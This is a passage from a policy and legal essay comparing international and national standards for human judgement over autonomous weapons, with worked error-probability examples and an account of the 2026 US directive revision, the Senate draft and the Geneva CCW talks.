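On these made-up figures, the munition surprises its commander much less often than the missile does, but its surprises can be worse. The missile hits the military building it was aimed at while a passer-by is outside, whereas the munition may hit a farmer's harvester when there was no military target at all. How the two compare depends on the software's error rate in that place. The objection therefore works against requiring "full" understanding, but it doesn't settle how much a commander needs to know about the machine.

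### Whether each attack needs its own judgement

ICRAC, Article 36 and the ICRC tie human judgement to specific attacks. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object attacked, which supports their position. The US and UK standards leave more room for judgement beforehand. On this view, a commander who has set tight limits on a weapon's use and knows from testing how often it errs may understand enough to launch it without seeing each target.

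The second view has some merit, since having a person look at each target may add very little. If the officers who described Lavender were right, a person checked each name, but the check could not reveal most of the errors. Good testing might protect more people than such a brief check.

Testing supplies only part of what the commander needs, however. Let *q* be the chance that the munition mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a tank, and *n* the number of civilian vehicles it examines before it finds a real one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

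1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose testers find that *q* is 2%. The chance of at least one mistake is then 17% with nine tractors in the fields, 55% with 40 vehicles out at harvest time, and 98% if 200 vehicles full of refugees come down the road. Testing can measure *q*, at least for the conditions tested, but estimating *n* requires recent knowledge of the area. Judging in advance is therefore more defensible where *n* stays close to zero, as it may on an empty stretch of sea, than where it can rise from nine to 200 within an hour.

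Test results also go out of date unless someone keeps checking them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The survey covered officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but an army that relies on advance testing has to monitor its systems well after deployment.

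The disagreement also depends on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify how large one may be. If the launch of 12 munitions is a single attack, the commander can make one judgement for all of them, but if every dive is an attack, the commander needs to have judged each of the 12 separately.

Suppose 11 enemy tanks are in empty fields and the twelfth is beside a school, where a strike would probably kill 20 children. That is an average of fewer than two deaths per tank across the whole launch. Britain's 1998 declaration gives some support to this averaging, because it measures military advantage over an attack as a whole. A commander who judged each target separately would destroy the 11 tanks and leave the twelfth, giving up little of the advantage and sparing all the children.

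The protocol limits the averaging by forbidding attackers to bombard clearly separate military targets in a town or village as if they were one. A commander can't avoid this rule by drawing a single search box around the village, but the rule gives less protection on open farmland, where the houses are scattered.

### A ship, a village and a swarm

The standards differ most clearly when applied to particular weapons. The entries below follow from each standard's wording, and its authors might dispute some of them.

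| Standard | Ship's defence against missiles | Munition near the village | Swarm with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Not allowed | Allowed only if a person deliberates about each target | Not allowed |
| Article 36 | Allowed if switching on automatic mode counts as starting the attack | Allowed only if the operator starts each attack | Doubtful, because nobody learns why the software chose a target |
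| United States | Allowed | Possible after review by senior officials | Possible after review by senior officials |
| ICRC | Allowed | Probably not, because civilians live there | Only against objects, briefly, in an area without civilians |
| UK | Allowed | Depends on the limits and the supervision | Depends on the limits |

A missile that skims the waves may come into a ship's view only 24 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in 80 seconds, and at 800 metres a second, in 30. If the crew need 13 seconds to understand and decide about each missile, as in the earlier time budget, they can deal with only two of the faster missiles before impact, and four at once would overwhelm them. This estimate leaves out the time their own interceptors need.

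ICRAC's standard would forbid the operators of such defences to use automatic mode, since that leaves them at most a short time to veto an attack. This is a serious weakness in the standard, because few people object to these defences. Suchman leaves them out of her argument against autonomous weapons. The 2023 US directive exempts them from senior review if a person supervises them and they don't select people as targets.

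The ship's crew still need to understand a lot, but they can learn most of it before the first missile appears. They need to know which aircraft are due, how those aircraft identify themselves, what else could resemble a missile, and which mode the system is in. The Patriot crews lacked some of this knowledge in 2003, and Patriot missiles shot down two aircraft even though people supervised the system. For missile defence, a useful standard would therefore specify what the crew must check before they switch on automatic mode, and how often they must recheck it.

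Near the village, the facts that matter keep changing. Someone may climb into the harvester or walk down the road after the commander has approved the mission. Unlike the ship's crew, the operator faces no incoming missile, so she has time to look at each target. Making the munition circle until she approves is a feasible precaution, and the commander has a strong legal reason to take it. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun might reasonably decide not to require the operator's approval, because jamming could block it.

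The third case is a swarm of 12 munitions sent over the ridge for 30 minutes with no radio link, so nobody will be able to stop any of them. If each picks the wrong object 12% of the time, the commander should expect between one and two wrongful strikes, and the chance of at least one is 78% if the errors are independent.

The swarm exposes a problem with the duty to cancel an attack. The attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful, but this can't become apparent to people who can't observe the target. Under this rule alone, a commander who launched without a view of the target would have a lighter duty than one who kept a camera on it. The duty of precaution closes much of this gap because it also governs the choice of weapon. If a supervised weapon could have done the same job, the commander needs a good reason for using one that nobody could watch.

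A swarm with no link to its operator could still be lawful against warships in a closed stretch of sea, where the targets are military by nature and no one else is present. Over farmland, the commander would have to know before launch everything the operator would have seen during the flight if there were a link. In a populated area, no reconnaissance can provide that knowledge for the next 30 minutes.

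### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The US is revising its policy on these cases. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum also promised a classified annex, so the public may never see the whole policy.

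The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision should contain. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requires AI systems that respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

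It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this definition is stricter than the directive. The swarm beyond the ridge would not meet it, because nobody can monitor or correct the swarm. The Pentagon could argue that "as needed" allows weapons with tight limits and a timer. It will have to settle this in the new directive if the directive is to guide anyone who buys or launches such a swarm.

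A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a hurried revision (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He lists what the 2023 version protects: weapons that function as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow termination and resist enemy manipulation. He also raises the danger, mostly overlooked by the standards above, that an enemy might trick a US weapon into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. An operator would then need to recognise deception as well as ordinary mistakes.

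The Pentagon's public account of its own directive has been confusing. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon, but many readers will have thought that a person approves each attack.

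US policy has treated misunderstanding between people and weapons as a possible cause of harm since at least 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that year that the first version of the directive listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended attacks, along with malfunctions and coding errors.

### The Senate's draft

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a more detailed standard for the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds several requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its operation. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data, have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

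These requirements would give the operator above the village a right to the information she needs for a veto. They would be hard to meet with a swarm that has no link. But the draft does not say how much data is adequate, so an army could satisfy it with a screen that shows a label and a score.

The draft would also ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the missing record of errors that operators catch. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, making thorough checks less likely. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses"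 of them.

The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the details to the department. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, which had not become law by early December.

### The Geneva talks

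States in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023, their expert group, which works by consensus, agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation, and train the people who operate them. The drafts its chair circulated in 2025 went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

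That wording combines judgement and control, but a person can have one without the other. A commander exercises judgement by deciding, on good information, to launch a weapon. Control means being able to affect what the weapon does, through limits set beforehand or commands sent later. The commander of the unlinked swarm may have judged carefully, but their only control after launch is the limits already set. An operator with an abort button and a frozen picture has some control but no current information on which to base a judgement. A rule that requires both is stronger than the US standard, but "context-appropriate" lets each state decide how much of either a given weapon needs.

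In November 2026, the convention's review conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus, which let opponents, including the United States and Russia, block the proposal. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

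The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will not decide whether it binds them until the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Until the experts finish, each state will decide for itself, under the existing law of war and its own policy, how much its operators and commanders must understand before they use an autonomous weapon.
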